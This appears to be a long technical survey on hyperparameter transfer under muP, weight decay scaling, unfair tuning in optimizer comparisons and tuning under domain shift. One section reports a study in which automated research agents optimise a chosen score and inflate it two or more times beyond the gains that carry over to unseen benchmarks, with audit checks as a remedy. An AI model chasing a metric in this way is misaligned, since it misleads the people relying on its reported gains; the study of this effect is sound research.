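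The maximal update parameterization, or muP, is the best-known way of rewriting settings so that their best values stay the same as a network gets wider. Its main rule follows from how sums grow. One output of a layer is y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where each of the n inputs has size about 1. The starting weights are random and have size about 1/√n, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and y has size about 1 at any width.

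For a single training example, Adam moves every weight by about η in the direction that pushes y the same way, so the changes add up and y changes by about ηn at width n. With η = 0.001, that is 0.26 at width 256 but 4.1 at width 4,096, which is several times the size of y. muP therefore scales the hidden layers' learning rate in inverse proportion to the width, so a rate of 0.001 at width 256 becomes 0.0000625 at width 4,096.

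Other layers need different rules. The embedding layer turns each word into a list of numbers by looking up one row of a table. This involves no sum over the width, so the layer's learning rate can stay the same as the network widens. The output layer does sum over the width, so muP multiplies its result by 1/n. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) tabulates these rules and tests them on mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. A learning rate of 0.02 was at or near the best at widths of 128, 256 and 512.

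Keeping the changes in y the same size doesn't guarantee that the best learning rate stays the same. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) gives the first proof that the best learning rate does stay the same under muP, for networks with no nonlinear functions, trained by gradient descent with the first and last layers fixed. In the simplest case, after one step on one example, the network's output is a polynomial in η. Under muP, the coefficients of η² and higher powers vanish as the width grows, while the coefficient of η approaches a fixed number. The loss therefore becomes a quadratic in η whose minimum stays at a positive value. Under the standard parameterization, the best learning rate falls towards zero.

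After one training step, the gap between the best learning rate at width n and its infinite-width limit shrinks like 1/√n, so halving the gap takes a network four times as wide. A proxy model can therefore be too narrow to tune on. In *Extending μP* (2026), the best rate settled after a width of 128 for AdamW but only after 256 for the optimizers ADOPT and LAMB, so the safe proxy width depends on the optimizer.

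There is still no proof for ordinary networks. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), small effects of width can build up over a long run and shift the best learning rate. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) adds that the best rate may converge too slowly to be useful, and that the limit moves as training gets longer.

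### Does weight decay do most of the work?

Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In PyTorch's version of AdamW, each step multiplies them by 1 − ηδ, where η is the learning rate and δ is the weight decay coefficient. Gradient updates make the weights grow, and eventually this growth balances the decay. From then on, each step changes the weights by a fraction proportional to √(ηδ), so the learning rate and the weight decay matter only through their product.

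When a network becomes 16 times wider, muP divides the learning rate η by 16. If the weight decay δ stays the same, the fraction by which each step changes the weights eventually falls by a factor of 4, as muP's theory requires. If δ is multiplied by 16, ηδ is unchanged and so is the eventual fraction. Several groups have found that learning rates transfer well only when δ is increased in this way, which contradicts the theory. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) confirmed this finding in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, using language models of up to a billion parameters.

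Kosson and colleagues explain this by the size of the batch. The argument that y changes by ηn treats each update as if it came from a single example. In a batch of B examples, the other examples also change y. If their gradients are independent, each one's effect is weaker by a factor of √n, but their combined effect grows as √B, so it exceeds the example's own effect by a factor of about √(B/n). Each token counts as an example, so with 1,048,576 tokens per batch and a width of at most 6,144, the ratio is at least 13. Early in training, different examples produce similar gradients and muP's assumption holds. It soon stops holding, and in the layers that Kosson and colleagues measured, a given fractional change in the weights then had about the same effect at both widths.

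On this account, muP's rule helps mainly at the start. Lowering η and raising δ by the same factor m makes the first updates m times smaller, relative to the weights, and they then catch up, which works like an extra warmup. In a simplified model with a constant learning rate, the updates after t steps are

1 / √(1 + (m² − 1)(1 − ηδ)²ᵗ)

times the size they would have had without muP. For m = 16 and ηδ = 0.0004, this starts at 1/16 and reaches one half after about 5,600 steps, although in practice the updates caught up faster.

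If muP is really a warmup, an ordinary warmup should be able to replace it. Kosson and colleagues tested this with mixed results. Lengthening a linear warmup from 10% to 50% of the run didn't reproduce muP's benefit. Adding a second warmup factor, which starts at 1/m and rises roughly exponentially, restored good transfer, but it sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. The measurements are strong evidence that muP's assumptions fail in these models. The case that only the warmup matters is weaker, because the replacement didn't quite match muP.

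The two explanations mostly lead to the same recipe, which is to divide the learning rate by the growth in width and multiply the weight decay by the same factor. A user can easily miss the second step. PyTorch multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate, so scaling the learning rate by muP and leaving the weight decay at its usual 0.1 gives the version that transfers badly. The update in the original AdamW paper multiplies the weights by 1 − δ, where the weight decay δ is not multiplied by the learning rate, so leaving δ unchanged gives the version that works.

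### Deeper models

muP covers width only. Hayou's formula for the best learning rate after one step contains a factor of 1/L, where L is the number of trained layers. In these simple networks, a rate tuned at 4 layers is four times too high at 16 layers, however wide both networks are.

In *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, Hou, Graham and Yurtsever (2026) tuned a 12-layer proxy on CIFAR, a set of small images, and used muP to transfer its settings to four larger image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Three had a depth close to the proxy's and came within about one percentage point of the accuracy achieved by tuning directly on ImageNet. The settings worked less well on the fourth, Swin-B, which has a stage with 18 blocks. It reached 79.9% accuracy, compared with 82.5% when tuned directly.

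The experiment also changed the dataset and batch size, which muP isn't guaranteed to handle, and it used one run per model. But the same changes didn't cause problems for the three shallower models, and Swin-B's accuracy stalled in mid-training and recovered as the learning rate decayed, which suggests that the rate was too high for the deep stage. Hou and colleagues propose a competing method with a fixed constant, chosen on models of width 128 to 256. On CIFAR, this constant also failed at widths of 512 and above, where halving it restored most of the accuracy.

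Several rules extend muP to depth by multiplying each block's output by m⁻ᵅ when the network becomes m times deeper. Depth-muP uses α = 0.5 and CompleteP uses α = 1. Dey and colleagues found that only α = 1 kept the best learning rate and the best starting weights stable from 2 to 128 layers. At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed about 12% less compute than muP when each used its best shape, and 34% less at 179 layers. The choice of learning rate mattered less in runs of 20 tokens per parameter with tuned weight decay than in short runs of 300 million tokens, so a short proxy run can exaggerate how precisely a setting must be tuned.

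Other groups disagree about which rule works:

| Source | Optimizer | Result across depths |
|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) | MuonH | Best rate halves from 8 to 24 layers with no depth rule, and stays nearly constant with Depth-muP |
| *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) | Muon with AdamW | CompleteP's rule roughly works, Depth-muP's fails |
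| *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) | Muon and AdamW | Best rate almost constant at fixed width with Muon, shifts slightly with AdamW |

These studies used different architectures and optimizers, so their results may all be correct. The width rule also depends on the architecture. For transformers that keep their weights normalized, *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) proposes dividing the hidden learning rate by the growth in width raised to the power 3/4. For a network 16 times wider, that means dividing by 8 instead of 16. Transfer rules are themselves tested over a limited range, so a developer who changes the architecture or optimizer should check the rule on two or three small models before relying on it.

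### Longer runs and larger batches

Proxy runs are usually short as well as small, and the best learning rate falls as training gets longer, even under muP. Apte tested runs of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps and found that the best rate was inversely proportional to the cube root of the length. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, found that it was inversely proportional to the square root instead. They note that Bjorck and colleagues had fitted exponents from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on model size.

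The choice of exponent makes little difference over a short range. For a run four times longer, the cube root lowers the rate to 63% of its original value and the square root lowers it to 50%, a difference that a coarse search could miss. The choice matters more over a long range. Apte's largest run was about 75 times longer than the shortest tuning run, far beyond the fourfold range in which Apte had tested the rule. At that length, the cube root lowers the tuned rate of 0.02 to about 0.0047, close to the 0.0048 that Apte used, while the square root would have lowered it to 0.0023.

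Other experiments showed smaller shifts in the same direction. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the best rate under muP fell from 1.5 at 2,000 steps to 1.0 at 20,000 steps, in that setup's units. A 1.24-billion-parameter model then trained successfully at 1.0 for 190,000 steps, though, as the report on that run points out, a single run doesn't show that 1.0 was still the best rate. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes a slight downward trend in the best rate for mixture-of-experts models trained on up to 100 billion tokens. Doubling a model's width left the best rate about the same at each training length, so width and length can be handled separately.

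The best shape for the decay schedule also depends on the length of the run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues divided training into 16 intervals and tried 4,842 schedules in which the learning rate stayed the same or dropped after each interval. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer run. An early drop helps a short run but leaves a longer run with too low a rate for the rest of training. A developer who picks the schedule that is ahead at an early checkpoint will therefore tend to choose one that decays too soon.

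When the batch size grows by a factor of k, Mlodozeniec and colleagues multiply the learning rate by √k. This square-root rule follows from treating training as a steady drift plus random noise. When noise dominates, Adam divides each gradient by roughly the size of the noise. A batch k times larger has √k times less noise, so each step contains √k times more drift. Multiplying the learning rate by √k as well makes each step drift k times as far, and the same data provide 1/k as many steps, so the total drift is unchanged. The random part is unchanged too. The higher learning rate makes each random step √k times longer, but independent random steps add up as the square root of their number, so taking 1/k as many steps cancels the increase.

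Their combined rules for the hidden layers, when one dimension of the setup grows by a factor m, are:

| Setting | Width | Depth | Batch size | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | ÷ m | × mᵅ⁻¹ | × √m | ÷ √m |
| Weight decay | × m | unchanged | × √m | ÷ √m |
| Block output | unchanged | × m⁻ᵅ | unchanged | unchanged |

Suppose the target model is 4 times as wide and twice as deep as the proxy, with 4 times the batch size and 16 times the tokens. With α = 1, the learning rate is divided by 4 for the width and by 2 for the batch size and tokens together, so it falls to an eighth. Weight decay doubles. Their product ηδ falls to a quarter, but the run has four times as many steps, so the total decay over the run stays the same. With α = 1, the total stays the same for every combination of changes in the table, which gives a simple check on whether someone has applied the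 rules consistently. With α = 0.5, making the network m times deeper divides the total by √m.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned a model with 50 million parameters on 1.6 billion tokens, then transferred the settings to a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 26 billion tokens. They tried both shared settings and separate settings for each type of layer. Shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match separate ones on the small model, but only 1.32 times as much on the large one. Separate settings still helped at the larger scale, but anyone predicting the gain from the small model would have overestimated it.

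They also found that both α = 0.5 and α = 1 worked across depths, contrary to Dey and colleagues. They used one dataset and one type of decay schedule, and warn that the rule for training length might change with the schedule.

### Weight decay over a long run

Apte lists the training recipes of three recent large models, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their developers trained them on 15.5 to 32 trillion tokens with a weight decay of 0.1, and lowered each model's learning rate to about a tenth of its peak by the end of training.

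If the weight decay δ stays constant in such runs, the weights shrink as the learning rate η falls. With AdamW, the weights settle at a size proportional to √(η/δ), so a tenfold fall in η lowers that size by a factor of about 3.2. Apte saw the same kind of shrinkage with Muon throughout the later part of training. The proposed remedy is to multiply δ by the current learning rate divided by its peak. This keeps η/δ constant, so the size of the weights stays constant too.

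In the quadratic example, let the loss be λ(w − c)²/2, with its minimum at c. Gradient descent with constant weight decay δ settles at w = λc/(λ + δ), which is 0.91 when λ = 1, c = 1 and δ = 0.1. Further training does not bring w closer to 1, because the pull towards zero weakens only as fast as the learning rate does. Under the scaled rule the pull weakens faster, and w reaches the minimum if the learning rate falls slowly enough.

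In Apte's largest experiment, which trained a model with 932 million parameters, scaled decay reached the standard run's best loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. The gain generally grew with model size, but the largest model was more than 300 times smaller than GLM-4.5. Both versions used δ = 0.1. The scaled version applies less decay over the whole run, so the standard version might achieve part of the same gain with a smaller δ.

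## Tuning that published results leave out

Many papers that introduce a method leave the same doubt as Apte's about how well the rival was tuned. The inventors have usually searched for settings that suit their own method but run the older one at its defaults or at settings copied from an earlier paper. Readers can't tell from the two final scores how much of the difference came from the search.

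A method can also seem to work without tuning because its hyperparameters were tuned earlier. The AdEMAMix entry that came twelfth on the AlgoPerf leaderboard ran without tuning during the contest, but Kasimbeg and colleagues had already picked its configuration from 100 that they tried on the same workloads. They disclosed this, but when a paper leaves out such a search, readers might think the reported configuration was the first one tried. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (Nado, Shallue and colleagues, 2021) points out that a claim of "no tuning needed" takes a lot of work to support, because it requires tests on problems that weren't used to develop the method.

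### How much the search adds to a score

The best validation score from a set of trials is partly luck, an effect called maximization bias, so a method can win a comparison because it got more trials. If all settings are equally good and evaluation noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 10 trials will score about 1.5 points above the mean, on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. A team that tries 100 settings of its own method and 10 of an equally good rival will therefore tend to see its own method ahead by about one point.

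Fresh test data removes that lead completely. The result is different if some settings really are better than others. The table gives the winner's expected lead over the method's average and adds a case in which the settings' true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of one point.

| Trials | Equal settings, validation data | Equal settings, fresh data | Unequal settings, validation data | Unequal settings, fresh data |
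|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

When the methods get unequal numbers of trials, the one with 100 still leads by 0.7 points on fresh data. Its chosen model is better, but the rival method would have caught up if it had been given 90 more trials.

Luck in training is harder to remove. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so two runs with the same settings can produce models of different quality. If a team keeps the best of 20 runs, that model's advantage is real and remains on fresh data, but someone who retrains it from the published settings should expect only an average result.

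A model should be evaluated on data that was not used to choose its settings. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that choosing settings on the test set inflates accuracy, and that comparing the result with a model tuned on validation data is unfair. The experiments used random search, which ignores earlier results when it picks the next setting. A search that uses earlier results, including a person adjusting settings by hand, could overfit the test set more.

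Tuning can give worse results than not tuning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed data from published searches. Overfitting to the validation score was usually mild, but in about 10% of cases the chosen setting did worse on new data than the default or the first setting tried.

### The expected best score at each budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that papers report a curve instead of a single best score. The curve gives the score that a user should expect from the best of n random trials, for every n up to the number actually run. The estimate is

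E(n) = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ],

where the sum runs over the measured scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less. The bracket is the probability that the best of n trials scores exactly v. The calculation needs no new training runs, since the search has already produced the scores.

Suppose four trials of method A scored 70, 71, 72 and 73, and four trials of method B scored 50, 60, 70 and 80.

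| Trials n | Expected best of A | Expected best of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5 | 65.0 |
| 2 | 72.1 | 71.3 |
| 3 | 72.4 | 74.4 |
| 4 | 72.6 | 76.2 |

Method A is the better choice for someone who can run only one or two trials, and B is better for anyone who can run more. A paper that reported only the best scores, 73 for A and 80 for B, would make B look like the better choice for everyone.

The last row also shows a flaw in the formula. The best of B's four trials was 80, but the formula gives 76.2 because it allows the same trial to come up more than once. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the estimate is biased, found that it tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased alternative, which averages the best score over all sets of n different trials. In the example, this already puts B ahead at two trials, by 73.3 to 72.3. The bias is large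 here because there are only four trials, and it shrinks when n is small compared with the number of trials run.

In real comparisons, too, which method is better can depend on the tuning budget. On a task of sorting film reviews into five grades, Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a small neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to 10 trials, and the network for larger ones. Measuring the budget in trials rather than time favored the network, because each of its trials took 39 seconds on a graphics processor, while a logistic regression trial took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor. On the AlgoPerf benchmark, Kasimbeg and colleagues found that DiLoCo had the highest expected score for budgets of up to five hyperparameter settings, but NAdamW and Muon overtook it at larger budgets.

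The curve also shows how many trials it would take to reach a published score. Dodge and colleagues used it this way on a paper that introduced a model for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Matching the published score took two random trials for the simplest baseline and 20 for the new model. With many trials, every model in the comparison did substantially better than its published score, and the ranking depended on the number of trials. For a well-known question-answering model, matching the published score took 55 trials, or 18 days on one processor, though the original paper had reported no search. These figures depend on the search ranges that Dodge and colleagues chose, and the original teams probably tuned by hand, so the figures are better estimates of how much search a newcomer would need than of how much the inventors did.

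### An inherited learning rate

Unequal tuning reversed the order of two algorithms in the JumpStart study and has also distorted claims about the optimizers that train language models. Many papers since 2023 have reported that a new optimizer trains these models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, first posted in 2025 and revised in October 2026) tested whether such gains remain when AdamW's hyperparameters are properly tuned.

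Several of those papers had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, which uses a learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer no faster than well-tuned AdamW could therefore look twice as fast when compared with the untuned recipe.

Wen and colleagues compared 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter, with a few runs at 320. They first tuned every hyperparameter for six combinations of model size and training length. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, trying each value on a grid and keeping a new one if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no single change helped. For AdamW, the search covered eight hyperparameters, including ε, the warmup and the batch size.

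The full search would have taken too much compute on larger models, so the team looked for hyperparameters whose best value changed with model size or training length. For Muon and Kron, only the learning rate did, while AdamW also needed new values for warmup, weight decay and batch size. The team searched only these hyperparameters in six more combinations of model size and training length, then fitted a formula to all 12 results and used it to predict settings for 1.2 billion parameters. As a check, they ran the full search for AdamW at that size. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best one found.

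To measure speed, the study fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the number of training tokens. If an optimizer reaches some loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion according to the curve, the speedup is 1.3.

No optimizer achieved a speedup above 1.4. The fastest were Muon, Soap and Kron, which treat each layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. Their speedup was largest at 130 million parameters, fell to about 1.3 at the middle sizes, and was about 1.1 for Muon and Soap at 1.2 billion. At that size, the faster optimizers no longer gave better results on other tasks. After 193 billion tokens, AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten benchmarks and Muon 67.0%. The speedup is also measured in tokens, not time. Matrix-based optimizers do extra computation at each step. A good implementation can keep this overhead below 10%, but an overhead of 10% would cancel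 a speedup of 1.1.

Giving all optimizers the same settings would not have been fair either, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. In one comparison, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value removed its lead over Mars, another optimizer. Small errors like this matter because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. In one of Wen and colleagues' searches, changing AdamW's warmup and batch size lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263, or 1.1%. By the same rule, that corresponds to roughly 20% of the compute, about twice Muon's advantage at 1.2 billion parameters.

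There is strong evidence that weak baselines inflated the earlier claims. Tuning the learning rate alone accounts for a twofold gain, and the original Soap paper, one of the few to tune AdamW separately, reported a speedup of 1.4, close to what Wen and colleagues measured. The evidence that the advantage shrinks in larger models is weaker, because at 1.2 billion parameters the team used a full search to check its predicted settings only for AdamW. If the formula predicted slightly worse settings for Muon, Muon's speedup would look smaller than it is.

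Qiu and colleagues got a different result using different rules for adjusting settings to model size. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters, then scaled the learning rate by muP and reduced the weight decay (in the form that isn't multiplied by the learning rate) in inverse proportion to width. Muon, Soap and a third matrix-based optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the learning rate and weight decay were left unchanged as the model grew, the advantage quickly disappeared. Even with a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at the largest size.

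Qiu and colleagues also checked the larger models by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay for all four optimizers, and no change improved the loss, which makes their result hard to dismiss. But they trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, while Wen and colleagues went up to eight times that ratio. Each result may therefore hold in its own regime, and neither supports a general twofold speedup.

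### Two careful benchmarks with different winners

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) describes a similar study, done at about the same time, in which 2,900 models were trained using about 30,000 hours of processor time. AdEMAMix and Mars did best in the largest experiment, which used models with 720 million parameters. Wen and colleagues, who did not test AdEMAMix, found that Muon and the other matrix-based optimizers beat Mars.

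Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and Mars and AdEMAMix both reduce noise by combining gradients from several steps, so these optimizers should help most when batches are small. The teams probably chose their batch sizes to suit their hardware. Wen and colleagues used 128 chips, which need large batches to stay busy, while Semenov and colleagues appear to have used one to eight processors.

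This explanation fits AdEMAMix better than Mars. Semenov and colleagues found that Mars did poorly with the smallest batches but improved greatly with larger ones, ranking second when batches reached 262,000 tokens. It also ranked near the top in the 720-million-parameter experiment, which used batches of about a million tokens. Batch size therefore can't be the whole reason for Mars's high rank.

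For the larger models, Wen and colleagues point to tuning instead. Their best learning rates at 520 million parameters were 0.004 to 0.008, whereas Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, which they carried over from smaller models and in some cases did not retune. Wen and colleagues also tuned a separate learning rate for Muon's embedding layers. "Muon" also refers to more than one algorithm. Semenov and colleagues tested the basic version and one that applies weight decay to all parameters, and the second did much better at every size.

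Semenov and colleagues set up their benchmark to correct weak baselines. They tuned their 124-million-parameter models on 2.1 billion tokens and at first kept those settings for longer runs. When they tuned again at 16.8 billion tokens, AdamW did better with β₂ = 0.999 than with the usual 0.95, so the earlier settings had given them a weak baseline for the longer runs.

### Choices in the code

A comparison can be unequal even when both sides tune every setting they list, because their code also contains choices they don't list. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues examined PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that had replaced an older one called TRPO. PPO's code included extras such as reward scaling, a particular way of setting the starting weights, and a learning rate that falls during training. These extras contributed most of PPO's advantage over TRPO, more than the new objective did,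 although PPO is known for that objective. Andrychowicz and colleagues then put more than 50 such choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents to measure their effects.

Nado and colleagues found the same problem in two optimizers designed for large batches, LARS and LAMB, which rescale the update of each layer. LARS had become the standard optimizer for a speed contest in which a network must reach 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Nado and colleagues were the first to publish matching results with an ordinary optimizer, Nesterov momentum, at a batch size of 32,768. LARS and Nesterov momentum each had a median accuracy of 75.97% over 50 runs.

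Getting there took a long series of searches, partly because the LARS result depended on details in the contest code. The code used ordinary momentum instead of LARS for the biases and for the parameters of batch normalization (a step that rescales a layer's activity), and it exempted both from the penalty on large weights. The paper that introduced LARS didn't mention this mixture of optimizers. LAMB was even more sensitive to this choice in a longer test, reaching 27.3% accuracy when applied to all parameters and 76.3% when Adam handled the biases and normalization parameters.

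The shape of the learning rate warmup could determine whether LARS or Nesterov momentum performed better. The LARS code increased the rate linearly, while Nesterov momentum did better with a curve that rose slowly at first.

| Warmup | Nesterov momentum | LARS |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 75.79% | 75.97% |
| Slow start | 75.92% | 75.69% |

When both optimizers use the same warmup, one passes the target of 75.9% and the other misses it, whichever of the two warmups is used. A researcher who kept the warmup fixed for fairness would have unknowingly determined which optimizer won by choosing that warmup.

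LAMB's inventors had also claimed that Adam couldn't match it for the language model BERT at batch sizes above 16,384. Their Adam came from BERT's public code, which left out Adam's correction for averages that start at zero and made the learning rate jump at the end of the warmup. Nado and colleagues found the same jump in more than 3,000 copies of the code on GitHub. After correcting and tuning Adam, they scored 91.58 on a question-answering test at a batch size of 32,768, compared with LAMB's published 91.48. This refutes the claim that Adam can't match LAMB, but it doesn't show that Adam is better, because they tuned Adam afresh and took LAMB's score from its paper.

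The inventors of the optimizer Sophia claimed it was twice as fast as an AdamW baseline whose learning rate they had tuned. The tuning was sound, but according to Wen and colleagues, the code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise be. With properly shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage on models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

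AlgoPerf had two entries for Muon, written in different software frameworks, with benchmark scores of 0.285 and 0.423. Kasimbeg and colleagues removed the differences one at a time to find what caused the gap. Switching the framework added 0.012, dividing the matrix work among processors added 0.017, and copying the better entry's hyperparameters added 0.109. The hyperparameters therefore accounted for nearly four fifths of the gap. These shares depend somewhat on the order of the changes, since dividing the work added 0.040 when the better hyperparameters were already in place.

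### Agents that search against a score

Automated research agents can run this kind of search without a person choosing each trial. Usually, a language model proposes a change to a training program, a computer runs the changed program, and the agent keeps the change if a chosen score improves. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran such loops on four tasks and also measured each program on related benchmarks that the agent never saw. After 300 rounds, the gain on the score the agent was trying to improve was 2.0 to 2.6 times the gain on the unseen benchmarks.

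They also ran a loop without an adaptive agent, which picked changes at random from a list the language model had written at the start. The table gives the gains from both loops. The unseen gains are each average gain multiplied by the average share that carried over. The first row shows a fall in loss, and the others are in percentage points.

| Task | Agent, own score | Agent, unseen | Random changes, own score | Random changes, unseen |
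|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.073 | 0.057 |
| Teaching a model to follow instructions | 8.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Teaching a model arithmetic reasoning | 11.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Improving a prompt | 9.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

By its own score, the agent did about twice as well as random changes. On the unseen benchmarks, its lead was between 2% and 23%, which could easily be noise with three to five runs per task.

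Overfitting may not explain the whole shortfall, because the unseen benchmarks test somewhat different skills. A model that improves at school arithmetic won't necessarily improve as much at science questions. But 74% to 81% of the gain from random changes carried over to the same benchmarks, compared with 38% to 49% of the agent's, so the difference in skills is probably not the main cause. (Smaller gains may also carry over more easily.)

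Over 500 rounds, the number of distinct kinds of change the agent proposed fell by 50% to 70%, even though it kept editing different lines of code. He et al. therefore favoured rare kinds of change and rejected near-copies of recent ones. Every ten rounds, they also checked a separate audit score and undid recent work if that score had drifted too far from the agent's own. On average, 79% of the gain then carried over to the audit benchmarks, up from 44%, with almost no loss on the agent's own score.

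When a loop uses the audit score to decide which changes to keep, that score becomes validation data. He and colleagues therefore kept a third set of benchmarks that no part of the loop could read, and measured each final program on it once. On this set, 74% of the gain carried over, compared with 41% for the ordinary loop, so most of the improvement was real and not a product of the audit.

### Reporting the search and sharing the budget

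Tuning is still legitimate. A method that needs 100 trials may be worth using, but readers need to know about the trials to decide. Dodge and colleagues checked what 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference had reported.

| Item | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Best settings | 74% |
| Score on validation data | 24% |
| Search method | 14% |
| Number of trials | 10% |
| Range searched | 8% |

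Most papers reported enough detail to rerun their best configuration, but few reported enough to work out how much tuning it would take to find the best one for another dataset.

More recent evidence covers narrower fields. *Regime-Conditioned Evaluation in Multi-Context Bayesian Optimization* (2026) audited papers in Bayesian optimization, a field that studies search itself. Only 20% reported both the final result and performance during the search, and 98% did not vary the budget relative to the number of candidates. Five of the eight recent papers examined more closely published only combined figures, with no table of results for each condition. The 2018 survey measured different reporting practices, so these counts don't show whether reporting has improved.

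The problem also affects comparisons of training datasets, which researchers often judge by fine-tuning a model on each one and measuring the result. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) found that researchers often choose the hyperparameters for these studies arbitrarily, and that different choices can change which dataset looks better. It recommends trying a small pool of settings for each dataset and comparing the best results.

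*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a more careful protocol. Every optimizer got the same number of trials, 50 or 100 depending on the dataset. The team then retrained each winner from scratch with three random seeds and reported the average final score rather than the best score during training. They also reported the total compute used, about 1,400 processor hours. Each trial ran for only a fifth of the full training length, which saves compute but may favour settings that suit short runs.

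Giving each method the same number of trials is reasonable, but it doesn't account for every difference between them. An optimizer with seven hyperparameters has more to search than one with three, and one trial may take far more compute than another. Well-known methods also have an advantage because people have learned from years of use which values to try, and Dodge and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure this advantage. They suggest a more modest rule, under which a win by the method with the smaller tuning budget stands, because more tuning could only help it. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both.

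*Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) advises giving the baseline the same attention as the new method. It also suggests comparing a new search algorithm with random search given two, four or ten times the resources. If random search catches up when given twice the resources, the new algorithm is roughly twice as efficient.

These standards still rely on researchers to tune their competitors' methods as hard as their own, and Nado and colleagues doubt that self-reported baselines will always be fair. They would prefer contests in which entrants don't fully know the tasks in advance. AlgoPerf grew out of an effort they cite as a start, but its nine main workloads are public. This made it possible to choose the AdEMAMix configuration by searching on the same tasks later used to score it.

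## Choosing settings when the data will shift

Unlike AlgoPerf's entrants, someone building a system for real use can rarely tune it on the data it will receive. The validation data come from conditions the builder already knows, and the builder must choose settings before anyone has collected labelled data from the new conditions.

Suppose a team trains a classifier to recognize animals in wildlife-camera photographs from several sites, then uses it at a new site. The model can use the animal's shape or the background, because each species tends to appear against the same scenery at the old sites. Either cue gives the right answer for 90% of the old photographs. At the new site, shape is still right 90% of the time, but background is right only 50%. Three settings produce models that differ in how often they use the background.

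| Setting | Decisions based on background | Measured accuracy on 1,000 old photographs | True accuracy at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 89.6% | 86% |
| B | 50% | 90.1% | 70% |
| C | 90% | 90.5% | 54% |

All three settings have a true accuracy of 90% at the old sites, and chance moves each measurement by about one point. Tuning happens to pick C, which is 32 points less accurate than A at the new site. Testing on more photographs from the old sites would only confirm that the three are tied there, but 100 labelled photographs from the new site would almost always be enough to identify A.

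### Three ways to choose for an unseen domain

Research on domain generalization studies this problem directly. Researchers train a model on data from several sources, called domains, and test it on a domain left out of training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that papers in the field chose their hyperparameters in different ways, and that some didn't describe how. It introduces a shared testbed, DomainBed, and compares three rules for choosing hyperparameters.

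Pooled validation holds back a fifth of the data from each training domain and picks the setting that scores best on all the held-back data combined. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains one model for each training domain, omitting that domain, and averages each model's score on its omitted domain. The last rule uses labelled data from the target domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept this as a valid way to run a benchmark, but they included it for comparison and limited it to 20 evaluations on the target data, one for each setting.

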